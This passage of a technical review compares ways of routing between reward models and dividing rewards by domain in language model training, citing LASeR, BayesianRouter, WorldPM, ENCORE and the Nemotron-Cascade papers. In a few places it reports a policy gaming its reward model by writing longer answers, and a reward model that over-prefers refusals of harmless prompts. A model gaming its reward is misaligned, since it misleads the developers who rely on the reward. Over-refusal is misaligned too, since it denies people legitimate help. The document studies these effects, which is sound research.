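BayesianRouter came first on all five tests. It beat both ensembles while running only one reward model per pair. LASeR did worse than the best single model on every test, and worse than the majority vote too.

The leads over the best single model are small. On GSM8K, the lead is 1.1 points, or 15 of 1,319 questions. On MMLU it is about ten of 2,809 questions, and on MT-Bench it is two of 80 prompts. The main results include no averages or spread over repeated training runs, and the only such averages are in a side test of the offline router that compared two kinds of output layer. Winning all five tests is better evidence than winning one, but the three chat tests all measured the same trained policy, so there were only three separate training runs for each method.

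The best single model is a demanding standard because a developer would not normally know in advance which one it was, but here it would have been easy to guess. A 3-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.2 was the best single choice on four of the five tests, and it also had the highest accuracy of the four reward models on the RewardBench 2 pairs that Wu and Lu used. A developer who picked it would have come close to BayesianRouter without building a router.

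### Did the router choose the right models?

Wu and Lu tested the offline router's choices directly on labelled pairs. The familiar pairs came from HelpSteer3's test set, and the unfamiliar ones came from RewardBench 2.

| Method | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 79.8% | 84.5% |
| Majority vote | 83.2% | 85.6% |
| Best single model | 81.4% | 87.7% |
| Offline router | 90.3% | 87.9% |

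The router was almost nine percentage points more accurate than the best single model on familiar data, but its lead on unfamiliar data was about a quarter of a point, or eight pairs out of 2,939.

Both test sets contain only pairs that at least one of the four reward models judged correctly, so a perfect router would score 100%. This filtering inflates every method's accuracy but does not change how the methods rank, because every method would have been wrong on the excluded pairs. The offline router closed almost half of the gap between the best single model and a perfect router on HelpSteer3, and about 2% of it on RewardBench 2.

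A team with tens of thousands of labelled pairs from its own users might therefore benefit from an offline router. But it could also use those pairs to train a single reward model further, which Wu and Lu did not test. The RewardBench 2 result is more relevant to a team without such data.

The results by domain are less favourable to the router.

| RewardBench 2 domain | Offline router | Best overall model | Best model for the domain |
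|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.9% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| Precise instruction following | 65.6% | 68.4% | 70.9% |
| Mathematics | 86.8% | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Safety | 96.2% | 96.0% | 97.6% |
| Focus | 92.1% | 95.7% | 95.7% |

Factuality was the only domain where the router beat that domain's best model. On precise instruction following, it scored slightly below the 66.0% achieved by choosing at random. On mathematics, it scored more than five points higher than the best overall model, but always choosing the smallest model in the pool, a Skywork model with 0.6 billion parameters, would have scored even higher.

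If each domain counts equally, the router and the best overall model both average 85.1%. A fixed rule that sent each domain to its best model would average 87.7%. That figure is too optimistic, because it uses the test results to select the models, and a real system would also have to recognize the domain. Still, these results suggest that a fixed rule could beat a router that tries to predict the best model for each pair.

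The four reward models are small, general models with different strengths, and none was trained to specialize in one domain. The experiment therefore does not test Lambert's proposal to use a code reward model alongside general ones, and it included no code domain. A proper test would compare a router over trained specialists with one general model trained on all the specialists' data.

### Can the policy's loss show which reward model is right?

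During policy training, the router receives no feedback on whether a label was correct. LASeR and BayesianRouter both use the policy's DPO loss as a substitute, which may favour labels that match how the policy already ranks the responses.

The DPO loss for a pair is −log σ(z), where z measures how much more the policy has shifted from an earlier version of itself towards the preferred answer than towards the rejected one. Suppose the policy has shifted towards answer A, so that z is 1 if the label marks A as preferred and −1 if it marks B. A reward model that picks A gets a loss of 0.31, and one that picks B gets 1.31. The router will treat A as the better label because its loss is lower, even if B is the better answer.

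Wu and Lu reply to this objection that a poor reward model whose labels match what the policy already favors can keep the loss low only for a narrow range of answers, and that its loss will rise once other reward models have moved the policy elsewhere. They also argue that good reward models give consistent labels, which lead to lower and steadier losses. But consistent labels can still be wrong. For example, a reward model that always scores the longer answer higher is perfectly consistent and easy for the policy to learn from.

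They also tested the feedback in a simulation that trained the policy on labelled RewardBench 2 pairs instead of its own answers. The simulation shows how often each method's labels were right.

| Method | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 84.5% |
| Online stage only | 85.7% |
| Best single model | 87.7% |
| Online stage only, comparing the losses of all four models | 87.7% |
| Offline stage only | 87.9% |
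| BayesianRouter | 88.2% |

The ordinary feedback improved on random choice by 1.2 points but remained two points below the best single model, partly because some pairs have a high loss whichever reward model labels them. One variant removes this effect by calculating the loss for every reward model's label and rewarding the chosen model if the loss for its label is no higher than the average. Because a pair has only two possible labels, this rewards a model for agreeing with the policy, except when all four models agree. The variant still matched the best single model, so agreement with the policy was a fairly good guide to the right label on these pairs. Agreement could be a much worse guide where the policy has learned to produce flawed answers, such as overlong ones.

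Wu and Lu conclude from the simulation that BayesianRouter's gains come from more accurate routing, but the results only partly support this. BayesianRouter's labels were 0.6 points more accurate than the best single model's, a difference of 17 pairs, while its win rate on AlpacaEval-2 was 1.5 points higher. Among the single models, the best had labels 10 points more accurate than the worst, and its policy's win rate was only 3.1 points higher. At that rate, 17 more correct labels would raise the win rate by about 0.2 points, so chance or some other effect must account for most of the 1.5-point difference.

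Nguyen and colleagues compared using the loss as feedback with using answer correctness, where a reward model received credit for scoring a correct answer above an incorrect one. The average on the three reasoning tests was 73.9 with correctness and 76.3 with the loss, even though correctness should be the better guide. Part of the reason may be that pairs with two right or two wrong answers give no information about correctness-based credit. The result also suggests that LASeR can work without identifying the most accurate reward model.

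The researchers warn that the bandit could wrongly favour a reward model built on the same base model as the policy. Agreement between such models may reflect shared biases rather than accurate scoring.

### Why do the two papers disagree about LASeR?

LASeR beat the best single reward model in its own paper but lost to it in Wu and Lu's tests. Shorter training is one likely reason. Nguyen and colleagues ran LASeR for ten iterations, so the bandit made more than 4,000 choices on GSM8K, and its payoffs settled only after six to eight iterations. Wu and Lu trained for a single pass, so the bandit made fewer than 500 choices there. If LinUCB also settled too early on a poor reward model, it had little time to switch to a better one.

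The pools of reward models also differed. Nguyen and colleagues used chat models whose quality as reward models varied widely. The policy trained on GSM8K with the weakest one scored 68.9, slightly below its score before preference training, so avoiding that model helped a lot. The later paper used proper reward models, which all improved the policy by at least five points on GSM8K, so the bandit had less to gain.

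Both sets of results may be correct. Together they suggest that a bandit helps most when a developer has time for a long training run and a mixed set of reward models of unknown quality, and helps less when the developer already has a good general reward model. In each paper, the new method performed best, but researchers usually have more experience tuning their own method than a competitor's.

### The cost of routing and ensembling

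An ensemble of N reward models runs all N on every answer or pair, while a router runs only one and adds a small calculation. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues on GSM8K, averaging the scores of four models took about twice as long as LASeR. The calculations of LASeR's bandit added 1.3 seconds to a training step of about 36 seconds. BayesianRouter is slightly slower than LASeR because it runs a separate language model on each pair, but it was still much faster than a majority vote of eight reward models.

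Routing saves more time than memory. BayesianRouter may need any reward model for the next pair, so all of them have to stay loaded. In the test with eight reward models, they took up seven of the eight GPUs, leaving one to train the policy. LASeR needs only one reward model per batch, so it can load them one at a time. ARLISS needs the least memory because its reward models share most of their weights, but swapping adapters made it more than twice as slow as RODOS.

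Both time and memory matter less when the pool has only two models and one is clearly better but needs more compute. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge When Your Reward Model Is Uncertain* (Xu et al., 2025) uses a fast reward model for most pairs and a strong language model for the pairs where the reward model is uncertain. With the same number of calls to the strong model, choosing pairs by uncertainty was significantly more accurate on reward model benchmarks than choosing them at random, and it also improved policy training.

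This router sorts pairs by difficulty and does not need information about their domain. Its mistakes are also less harmful than those in the code example, provided the strong model is the better judge. Sending an easy pair to the strong model wastes money but should not make the label worse, and a hard pair that stays with the fast model gets the same label it would have had without a router. The main danger is a pair that the fast model labels wrongly with high confidence, because the router will not send it to the strong model.

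## Can a single reward model cover many domains?

A general reward model avoids routing errors because it doesn't need a router to choose a specialist for each pair. It scores every answer on the same scale, and it can handle prompts that belong to two domains at once, such as a request to explain a program to a child. It also makes better use of scarce preference data, because it trains on all the pairs instead of dividing them among specialists. If what the model learns in one domain carries over to others, training on each domain also helps with the rest.

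Several results so far fit this argument. One Themis model beat five specialist models, each on the criterion it specialized in. A model trained on NVIDIA's STEM preference pairs judged code better than one trained on NVIDIA's code pairs. Training on code also made CodeScaler better at judging mathematics and chat.

### Llama 3 returned to one reward model

Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2 but one for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a reward model "covering different capabilities", trained on all of Meta's preference data except samples with very similar answers. For some prompts, annotators also edited the chosen answer to improve it, which gave a ranking of three answers instead of two.

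Meta dropped the margin term from the loss because it helped less as the data grew. In describing the reward model, Meta doesn't say why it replaced two models with one. Llama 3 therefore shows that a large developer found one model good enough, but not that Meta tested one against two.

### Does judgement transfer between domains?

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested transfer using votes from online forums. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800,000 preference pairs from each of three forums, and another on Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone. The table gives percentage accuracy on benchmarks of AI-written answers.

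| Training data | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 83.3 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 62.0 | 62.9 |
| Stack Exchange, all boards | 84.4 | 72.5 | 76.7 | 62.1 | 62.8 |
| Reddit | 77.0 | 60.7 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 55.1 |
| Quora | 69.0 | 60.9 | 66.1 | 57.7 | 60.2 |

Training on votes from the mathematics board worked about as well as training on votes from Stack Exchange as a whole, and much better than training on votes from Reddit, which covers far more subjects. Voters on a mathematics board probably reward correct, complete and clear answers, and those qualities matter in other subjects too. The Qwen model had also already been trained on other subjects, so it only had to learn from the votes which qualities to score highly.

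The researchers then trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. More data helped models of every size on tests with planted errors or irrelevant answers. Only the largest model improved on all six tests with known right answers. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two of them but got worse on harder ones, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none.

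More data did not help at any model size on three tests of subjective preference. This is partly because the models relied less on length and formatting as training went on, while some of the people and AI judges who labelled the tests still favoured those features. After adjusting for style, the largest model beat the 7-billion-parameter model on the human-labelled tests, but more training data still did not help. The models apparently learn more about correctness than about subjective preference from forum votes.

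Forum votes are also useful as a first stage of training. For a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, starting from WorldPM raised the RM-Bench code score from 60.8 to 69.3. With 800,000 pairs from RLHFlow, an open project on reward models, it raised the score only from 72.2 to 73.5. A team with few code pairs of its own would therefore benefit most. However, some of the improvement may come from votes on code, since Stack Exchange has many programming questions.

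### Joint and separate training

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) compared joint and separate training on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions in 14 domains, including law, health and computer science. The reward models learned to judge whether worked solutions were correct, so the experiment involved no human preferences. Some models output only a score, while generative ones wrote a check of the solution before giving a verdict.

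The team trained each kind of model once on all 14 domains and once on each domain separately, then had it choose among 16 solutions per question. Separate training made the score-only models much worse. The generative models became only slightly worse, and in some domains they improved.

The joint models were trained on 84,098 solutions from all the domains, compared with 7,806 for the law specialist and 1,638 for the computer science specialist. The experiment therefore shows the harm from dividing a fixed collection by domain, a choice most developers face. It did not test whether a law specialist would lose if it also had 84,098 law solutions.

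Generative models probably need less data from each domain because they can use their existing knowledge when writing their checks of each solution. After joint training, the best generative model picked a right answer about 70% of the time, compared with 65% for the score-only models and 57% for a majority vote among the solutions. But it took 0.057 seconds per solution, more than 100 times as long as the score-only models, which took 0.0005 seconds.

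A reward model that does well on held-out pairs from its training domain may not transfer to other domains. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) points out that testing on those pairs shows only whether the model learned the training domain's preferences. The study tests its reward models on other domains without first giving them any examples from those domains.

If a domain has no preference labels, unlabelled text from it can still help. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a method with a two-part loss. One part trains the model on preferences from a labelled domain, and the other reduces the difference between the model's internal representations of the labelled and unlabelled domains. For transfer from English to three other languages on the SHP data, the method raised accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%.

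### Where pooling fails

Pooling preference datasets causes problems when their annotators preferred different answers to similar prompts. Suppose that for prompts that sound dangerous, annotators preferred a refusal in 75% of the pooled pairs and a helpful answer in 25%. If the reward model cannot distinguish the two groups, minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss makes it score refusals log(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10 higher than helpful answers. The refusal then scores higher in every pair, including the quarter where annotators preferred the helpful answer.

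*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. They trained an ordinary reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, on about 70,000 pairs pooled from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. The model correctly preferred refusals of offensive requests 99% of the time. On harmless prompts that only sound dangerous, it preferred the helpful answer 13.6% of the time, far below chance. Starting from a Skywork reward model instead raised this to 60.0%, so earlier training on broader preferences seems to have prevented much of the problem.

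The WorldPM experiments contain another failure. The table shows style-adjusted scores for reward models trained on three collections, without the first stage on forum votes.

| Training data | Mathematics (RM-Bench), 7B | Mathematics, 72B | Helpfulness (RMB), 7B | Helpfulness, 72B | Harmlessness (RMB), 7B | Harmlessness, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 70.7 | 72.8 | 74.3 | 77.8 | 72.7 | 69.4 |
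| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 72.1 | 73.7 | 78.4 | 79.8 | 69.7 | 69.6 |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 76.6 | 87.8 | 78.7 | 79.3 | 62.9 | 60.5 |

Models trained on the largest collection did much better on mathematics than those trained on the smallest, but 9 to 10 points worse on harmlessness. The collections differ in their sources and labels as well as their size, so pooling may not be the cause. The 7-billion-parameter models also scored about the same on RewardBench's safety pairs with all three collections. Still, a developer who looked only at the average score could easily miss a drop like this.

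### Do larger models shrink the gap?

For every collection in the same table, the 72-billion-parameter model was better than the smaller one at mathematics and helpfulness but worse at harmlessness, and starting from WorldPM did not change that.

Older results from Anthropic are more encouraging. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the company trained reward models on different mixtures of helpfulness data and red-teaming data, the latter from conversations where people try to provoke harmful answers. For larger models, accuracy averaged over helpfulness and harmlessness changed little across a wide range of mixtures and fell steeply only when one kind of data was almost absent.

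Both results can be right. A larger model can learn two goals from one mixture even if the proportions are not carefully tuned, but it still needs some good data for each goal. It also cannot resolve contradictory labels unless the prompt or the answers indicate which label should apply.

### Several scores from one model

A developer can keep the goals separate within one reward model by giving it several outputs, often called heads. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM this way in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They started from a general Llama 3 8B reward model, froze its weights, and added a layer with 19 outputs for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They fitted this layer to ratings from eight datasets.

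A small network called a gate then sets the weight g of each score r according to the prompt. The weights cannot be negative and add up to 1, and the reward is

R = g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + g₁₉r₁₉.

Suppose only correctness and safety mattered. Answer A scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for safety, and answer B scores 0.5 for correctness and 0.9 for safety. For a mathematics problem, ArmoRM's gate might give correctness a weight of 0.8 and safety 0.2, so A would win by 0.82 to 0.58. For a risky medical question, it might reverse the weights, and B would win by the same margin. A small change in these weights changes the reward only slightly, but Meta's rule for Llama 2 switched from one score to the other at a threshold.

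Most of the 19 scores tended to rise with verbosity. The researchers therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one, chosen so that the corrected score no longer correlated with verbosity on UltraFeedback:

corrected rᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it started from. The score rose from 65.1 to 76.8 on hard chat prompts and from 86.4 to 97.3 on reasoning, but fell from 99.4 to 96.9 on ordinary chat. Because the underlying language model did not change, it must already have held much of the information needed for these judgements. The experiment changed the outputs, training data and length correction together, so we cannot tell from it how much the gate contributed.

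ArmoRM did less well on human votes. In the WorldPM tests, it scored 60.2 on PPE Preference, while the model trained on a mathematics forum scored 62.9.

### Weighting the scores by their spread

ENCORE is a simpler way to set the weights. Li and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate the answers in their pooled safety data against ten rules on matters such as privacy and discrimination. They then trained a reward model with one output per rule. Rules whose ratings were spread more evenly were worse at predicting which answer people preferred.

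Entropy measures this spread. If p(z) is the share of answers that receive rating z, then

H = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which is highest when every rating is equally common. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on HH-RLHF, −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.93 on the two combined. ENCORE makes each rule's weight proportional to e^(−H/2), and the weights stay the same for every prompt.

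For example, a rule that spreads its ratings evenly over five values has an entropy of 1.61. One that gives 90% of answers one rating and the other 10% a different one has an entropy of 0.33. If these were the only two rules, the first would get 34% of the weight and the second 66%.

All the models below except the first started from Skywork's reward model. The scores are percentages on RewardBench's safety pairs.

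| Reward model | All safety pairs | Harmless prompts that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| One output, without the Skywork start | 66.6 | 13.6 |
| One output | 82.7 | 60.0 |
| Ten outputs, equal weights | 85.5 | 70.4 |
| Ten outputs, weights set by a gate | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| Ten outputs, ENCORE weights | 88.5 | 72.4 |

Separate outputs helped most on the harmless prompts, where the single score had been too high for refusals. The gate, based on ArmoRM's design, was only half a point better overall than equal weights. It might help more on a mixture of safety, mathematics and code, because those prompts differ more than prompts from a single domain.

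The weights mattered more when the team started from a different reward model, built on Llama 3 8B. Ten outputs with equal weights scored 77.7, below the 79.3 for a single output, while ENCORE scored 83.1.

A rule with high-entropy ratings could still be very informative, since its ratings may be evenly spread because the answers vary in quality. The paper includes a theorem that a maximum-entropy rule gets almost no weight in ordinary training, but the theorem assumes that such a rule cannot tell good answers from bad ones. The evidence for ENCORE is therefore the benchmark results and the correlations, which come from only ten rules.

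### Naming the domain in the prompt

Another option is to tell the reward model which domain or criterion applies, as Themis does for code. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a conditional reward model for a family of chat models, a single model that receives a different system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) for each kind of preference data. If one prompt accompanies pairs in which the more cautious response is preferred, and another accompanies pairs in which the more helpful response is preferred, the model can learn both preferences instead of a compromise.

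Someone still has to choose the instruction for each new prompt, so part of the routing problem remains. But a wrong choice should do less damage than it would with specialist models, because the single model has trained on every domain.

The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 chat model had mixed results after reinforcement learning. Its score rose from 77.1 to 79.6 on GSM8K and from 63.4 to 65.8 on MBPP, but fell from 42.0 to 39.8 on HumanEval-X, which tests code in five programming languages. These scores don't show how much of the change came from the instructions and how much from the rest of the training. The small gain from Themis's criterion prompts is more direct evidence of the effect of instructions.

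Lee and colleagues also gave the generative models the name of the domain, in an instruction such as "You are a law teacher". They left the name out on separate medical and legal tests, and the generative models still clearly outperformed the score-only ones.

### Borrowing knowledge from a language model

A reward model may judge mathematics badly because it knows too little mathematics, and more preference pairs are an expensive way to teach it. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, instead merged a general reward model with a language model tuned for mathematics or code. Both have to come from the same original model, so that their weights correspond. For the main layers, each merged weight is

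θ_merged = λ · θ_language + (1 − λ) · θ_reward.

In the main experiments, λ was 0.35, so a weight of 0.60 in the language model and 0.40 in the reward model would become 0.47. The method applies the same averaging to the representations of words or word pieces in both models' vocabularies, and keeps the reward model's output layer unchanged.

The first five columns give accuracy on parts of RewardBench. The last gives the share of GSM8K problems solved when the reward model picks the best of 16 answers. MetaMath and MAmmoTH are language models tuned for mathematics.

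| Reward model | Mathematics | Code | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | GSM8K, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, Llama 2 7B | 68.2 | 78.9 | 95.8 | 47.6 | 44.6 | 35.3 |
| Merged with MetaMath | 79.6 | 85.7 | 95.8 | 44.5 | 43.5 | 40.7 |
| Merged with MAmmoTH | 85.2 | 84.1 | 96.1 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 40.5 |
| Merged with a code model | 71.8 | 84.3 | 96.1 | 45.6 | 43.9 | Not reported |

Merging the reward model with either mathematics model greatly improved its judgement of mathematics and also helped with code. MetaMath improved the code score on this benchmark slightly more than the code model did, so the benefit may come partly from better general reasoning. The code model did not help the reward model choose better programs on MBPP, where the score stayed at 17.2. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the small number of problems that had any correct candidate programs.

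Outside the target domains the losses were small, at most 3.1 points on hard chat and 1.1 on safety. But the original reward model scored below 50% on both, so it had little ability to lose. A stronger general model might lose more. The method also worked on a Mistral reward model, raising its mathematics score from 55.0 to 85.0 while its code score fell from 93.5 to 92.6.

A developer can also merge models from more than one domain into the reward model. A merge weighted 0.2 for MAmmoTH, 0.2 for the code model and 0.6 for the reward model scored 85.2 on mathematics and 83.0 on code, close to the results of the separate merges. Unlike the averaged Themis specialists, these three models cannot have clashing score scales, because only the reward model produces scores.

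Merging requires no training on domain preference pairs, but Lin and colleagues used a small labelled set of them to choose λ, which controls how much domain knowledge the merged model takes in. They also tried training the general reward model on those pairs instead. This improved its accuracy on the pairs but raised its mathematics score on RewardBench only from 68.2 to 68.7, so the pairs were more useful for choosing λ than for training. The researchers tested only 7-billion-parameter models and did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether the merged models would resist overoptimization.

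## How do developers now divide rewards between domains?

Developers who publish their training methods now mostly divide rewards by how an answer can be checked. A program scores mathematics problems and contest code, and a learned model, usually a single general one, scores most of the rest. Wu and Lu observe that recent RLHF pipelines often rely on one reward model throughout training. Lambert's wish for a separate code reward has largely come true, but the reward is usually a set of tests rather than a model trained on preference pairs.

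A researcher says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that human preferences are too subjective to be an ideal target for reinforcement learning. Meta's "The Perfect Blend" (2024) assigned different judges to different tasks. The more recent accounts below come only from DeepSeek and NVIDIA, whose practices may not be typical of the industry.

### DeepSeek-R1 used rules first and reward models later

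Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, first trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning it on written examples beforehand. One rule compared its final answer with the known one, another checked the format, and nothing scored the reasoning. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it remained weak at writing and open-domain questions, which the training had not covered.

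For R1 itself, the team alternated fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Only the last stage added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness to the rules.

| Stage just completed | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval-2 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on conversational reasoning | 59.0 | 57.5 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 63.5 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
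| Fine-tuning on reasoning and general data | 78.1 | 64.6 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general data | 79.8 | 65.9 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

The first round of reinforcement learning raised the AIME score by 15 points and lowered the Arena Hard score by almost 4. The second raised AlpacaEval-2 by 25.5 points and Arena Hard by 16.7, but AIME by only 1.7. Each kind of reward seems to have helped mainly with its own kind of task. However, the prompts changed along with the rewards, and mathematics had less room to improve by the final stage, so this is not a controlled comparison.

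The gains in chat may also be overstated, since language models judge both chat tests. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* includes a "reward model prompt" that instructs a judge to write its own answer first, then compare two others for mistakes, helpfulness, relevance and concision. The wording is almost identical to Arena Hard's instructions for its judge. If DeepSeek's helpfulness preferences came from this prompt, as its heading suggests, they were AI feedback, and training pushed R1 towards answers that Arena Hard's judge rates highly.

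Even R1's safety depended partly on a separate risk control system, not only on the reward model. Guo and colleagues rate the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as that of GPT-4o's May 2024 version, and higher with the risk control system added.

### Nemotron-Cascade trains on one domain after another

*Nemotron-Cascade* describes five stages of reinforcement learning, each with its own prompts and reward. NVIDIA separated the stages partly for speed. A rule can check a mathematics answer almost instantly, but checking code requires running it, which takes longer, so the code checks would delay a batch that mixed the two.

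The table shows an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model at each stage. IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, such as word limits, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether it can fix real software bugs.

| Stage | Reward | Arena Hard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | None | 71.7 | 66.3 | 71.6 | 56.7 | 30.2 |
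| RLHF | General reward model | 89.9 | 45.5 | 75.1 | 67.3 | 33.3 |
| Instruction following | Rule check and reward model | 86.3 | 83.3 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 32.4 |
| Mathematics | Known answers | 84.0 | 84.7 | 80.2 | 68.1 | 32.5 |
| Contest code | Unit tests | 85.4 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 71.0 | 33.3 |
| Software repair | Comparison with a human fix | 85.8 | 83.7 | 81.4 | 71.4 | 38.5 |

Later stages mostly preserved the gains from earlier ones. Surprisingly, RLHF with the general reward model raised the LiveCodeBench score by 10.6 points, although NVIDIA had removed all mathematics and contest-coding prompts from that stage. Training with unit tests later added only 2.9 points. NVIDIA attributes the earlier gain to RLHF making the model less verbose and repetitive, which helps it reason within a limited length. The unit tests might have produced some of the same gain if they had come first. Even so, a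 reward model can improve performance in a domain where it scored no responses.

RLHF can also make a model worse at following instructions. NVIDIA reports that IFEval fell by 20.8 points during RLHF and attributes the drop partly to a conflict between the qualities people like in an answer and strict obedience to constraints.

NVIDIA left mathematics and contest coding out of RLHF because it trusted automatic checks more than the reward model in those domains. In an early run that kept the mathematics prompts, the AIME 2025 score dropped by 2%. This drop is direct evidence for dividing rewards by how answers can be checked, but it comes from a single informal comparison. The stage results also don't show how the same model would have done if NVIDIA had mixed all the domains.

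### What went into the general reward model

The reward model's 82,000 preference pairs include some that NVIDIA made in-house. For some of those, NVIDIA had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite a prompt to be slightly off-topic. A stronger model answered the rewritten prompt, and a weaker one answered the original. The stronger model's answer is the rejected one because it is well written but responds to the wrong question, so the reward model has to use the prompt to tell which answer is better. NVIDIA had also tried asking strong models directly for subtly wrong answers, but this didn't work.

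The 72-billion-parameter reward model that NVIDIA chose scored 95.2 on RewardBench, compared with 92.0 for a 7-billion-parameter version. The researchers also trained a separate 7-billion-parameter policy against each. The policy trained against the smaller reward model tended to raise its scores by writing longer answers. With the larger reward model, answer length was much more stable and the AIME 2025 score was about 3% higher, while code scores differed by less than 1%.

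NVIDIA also tried starting the reward model from WorldPM, which was trained on 15 million forum votes. This version did better early in training but finished at 94.1, slightly below the 95.2 of the version started from an ordinary Qwen model. WorldPM had helped a great deal when the further training used only 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, so forum votes may add little once a developer has ten times as many good comparisons.

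### Checks and judgements in one reward

Instruction following doesn't fit neatly on either side of the division. A program can count the words in a summary, but it will give full marks to a terrible summary that stays under the limit. When NVIDIA used such a rule alone in early experiments, chat quality fell. For its dedicated reasoning models it therefore combined the rule with the general reward model:

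reward = 1 + σ(z) if the answer meets the constraints, and 0 if it does not.

Here z is the reward model's score, measured in standard deviations from the average of the answers to the same prompt. An answer that meets the constraints gets 1.73 if it scores one standard deviation above average and 1.27 if it scores one below. An answer that breaks a constraint gets nothing, however well written it is. ReCode similarly counted its reasoning score only for programs that passed their tests.

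NVIDIA tried a second remedy on a model that can answer with or without written reasoning. It still used the rule by itself, but applied it only to answers without reasoning. The model's Arena Hard score fell by 2.1 points, compared with 3.6 for the reasoning model of the same size in the table.

Software repair is a different kind of exception, because tests could check it, but running them requires a separate software environment for every project. That had limited earlier work to about 10,000 problems. NVIDIA instead asked a language model whether each proposed fix was similar in meaning to the one a human had written, and used the probability it gave to "yes" as the reward. This raised the share of bugs fixed by an intermediate 14-billion-parameter model from 38.8% to 42.3%, while a plain comparison of the text raised it to 41.2%. The experiment did not include a reward from running the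 tests. A correct fix that looks nothing like the human one could score badly under this method, and how often that happens is unknown.

### NVIDIA reversed the order in 2026

In the first version, NVIDIA tried putting instruction following before RLHF and got much worse results. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) puts it first, using only the rule check. The change was partly due to a new generative reward model, which writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, gives each a helpfulness score, and ranks them. Training against it hardly affected instruction following, so RLHF could come later and repair the harm that the rule check had done to chat quality. NVIDIA had suggested in the first paper that a large generative reward model might solve this problem.

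The improvement takes more computation, because the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt and the reward model compares every pair. This makes 120 comparisons, where an ordinary reward model would give 16 scores.

The second version also separates domains less strictly. One stage mixes multiple-choice science questions, tool use and structured output, because NVIDIA saw no drop in performance from training on them together and their answers take similar amounts of time to generate and check. Training on long documents stayed separate because adding other tasks to that stage hurt unrelated benchmarks. These groupings depend on which tasks interfere with one another in practice, so a developer with a different model might choose different ones.

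For contest code, the reward is still 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Training for software repair now has two stages. In the first, a language model judges the fixes, because most of the problems have no environment to run them in. In the second, the model being trained works as an agent inside real repositories, and its reward comes from compilation and unit tests. NVIDIA evidently uses tests wherever running them is practical and a language model judge elsewhere.

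### Specialists that become one model

Both companies now also train specialist policies, or domain experts, which moves the specialization from the reward model to the policy. Each expert learns from whatever reward suits its domain, and a single student model then learns from all of them through on-policy distillation.

In NVIDIA's version, the student writes an answer to a prompt and the expert for that domain estimates how likely it would have been to write each token. The training signal for a token is

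advantage = log p_expert − log p_student.

If the expert gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is +0.69 and the token becomes more likely. If the expert instead gives it 0.1, the advantage is −1.10 and the token becomes less likely. This feedback is far more detailed than that from a test or a reward model, which gives one score to a whole answer.

NVIDIA distilled three experts into the student, all from the student's own training run. The mathematics expert was the model before reinforcement learning, which was already strong at mathematics. The other two were a version trained with RLHF and one that had gone through instruction-following training and the mixed stage. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* compares distillation with RLHF from the same starting point on Arena Hard v2.

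| Method | Training steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Distillation reached about the same creative writing score in a third of the steps, and a higher score on hard prompts. But one of the experts had been trained with RLHF, and the 52 steps don't include its training. Distillation transfers what one policy learned from a reward model to another policy, so someone still has to build the reward model first.

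This approach also makes routing almost trivial. NVIDIA takes prompts from a separate pool for each domain, so it already knows which expert to use as the teacher for each prompt and doesn't need a learned router. After training, users talk to only one model. The routing problem addressed in LASeR and BayesianRouter arises mainly when a developer has several general reward models and doesn't know which one ranks a given pair correctly.

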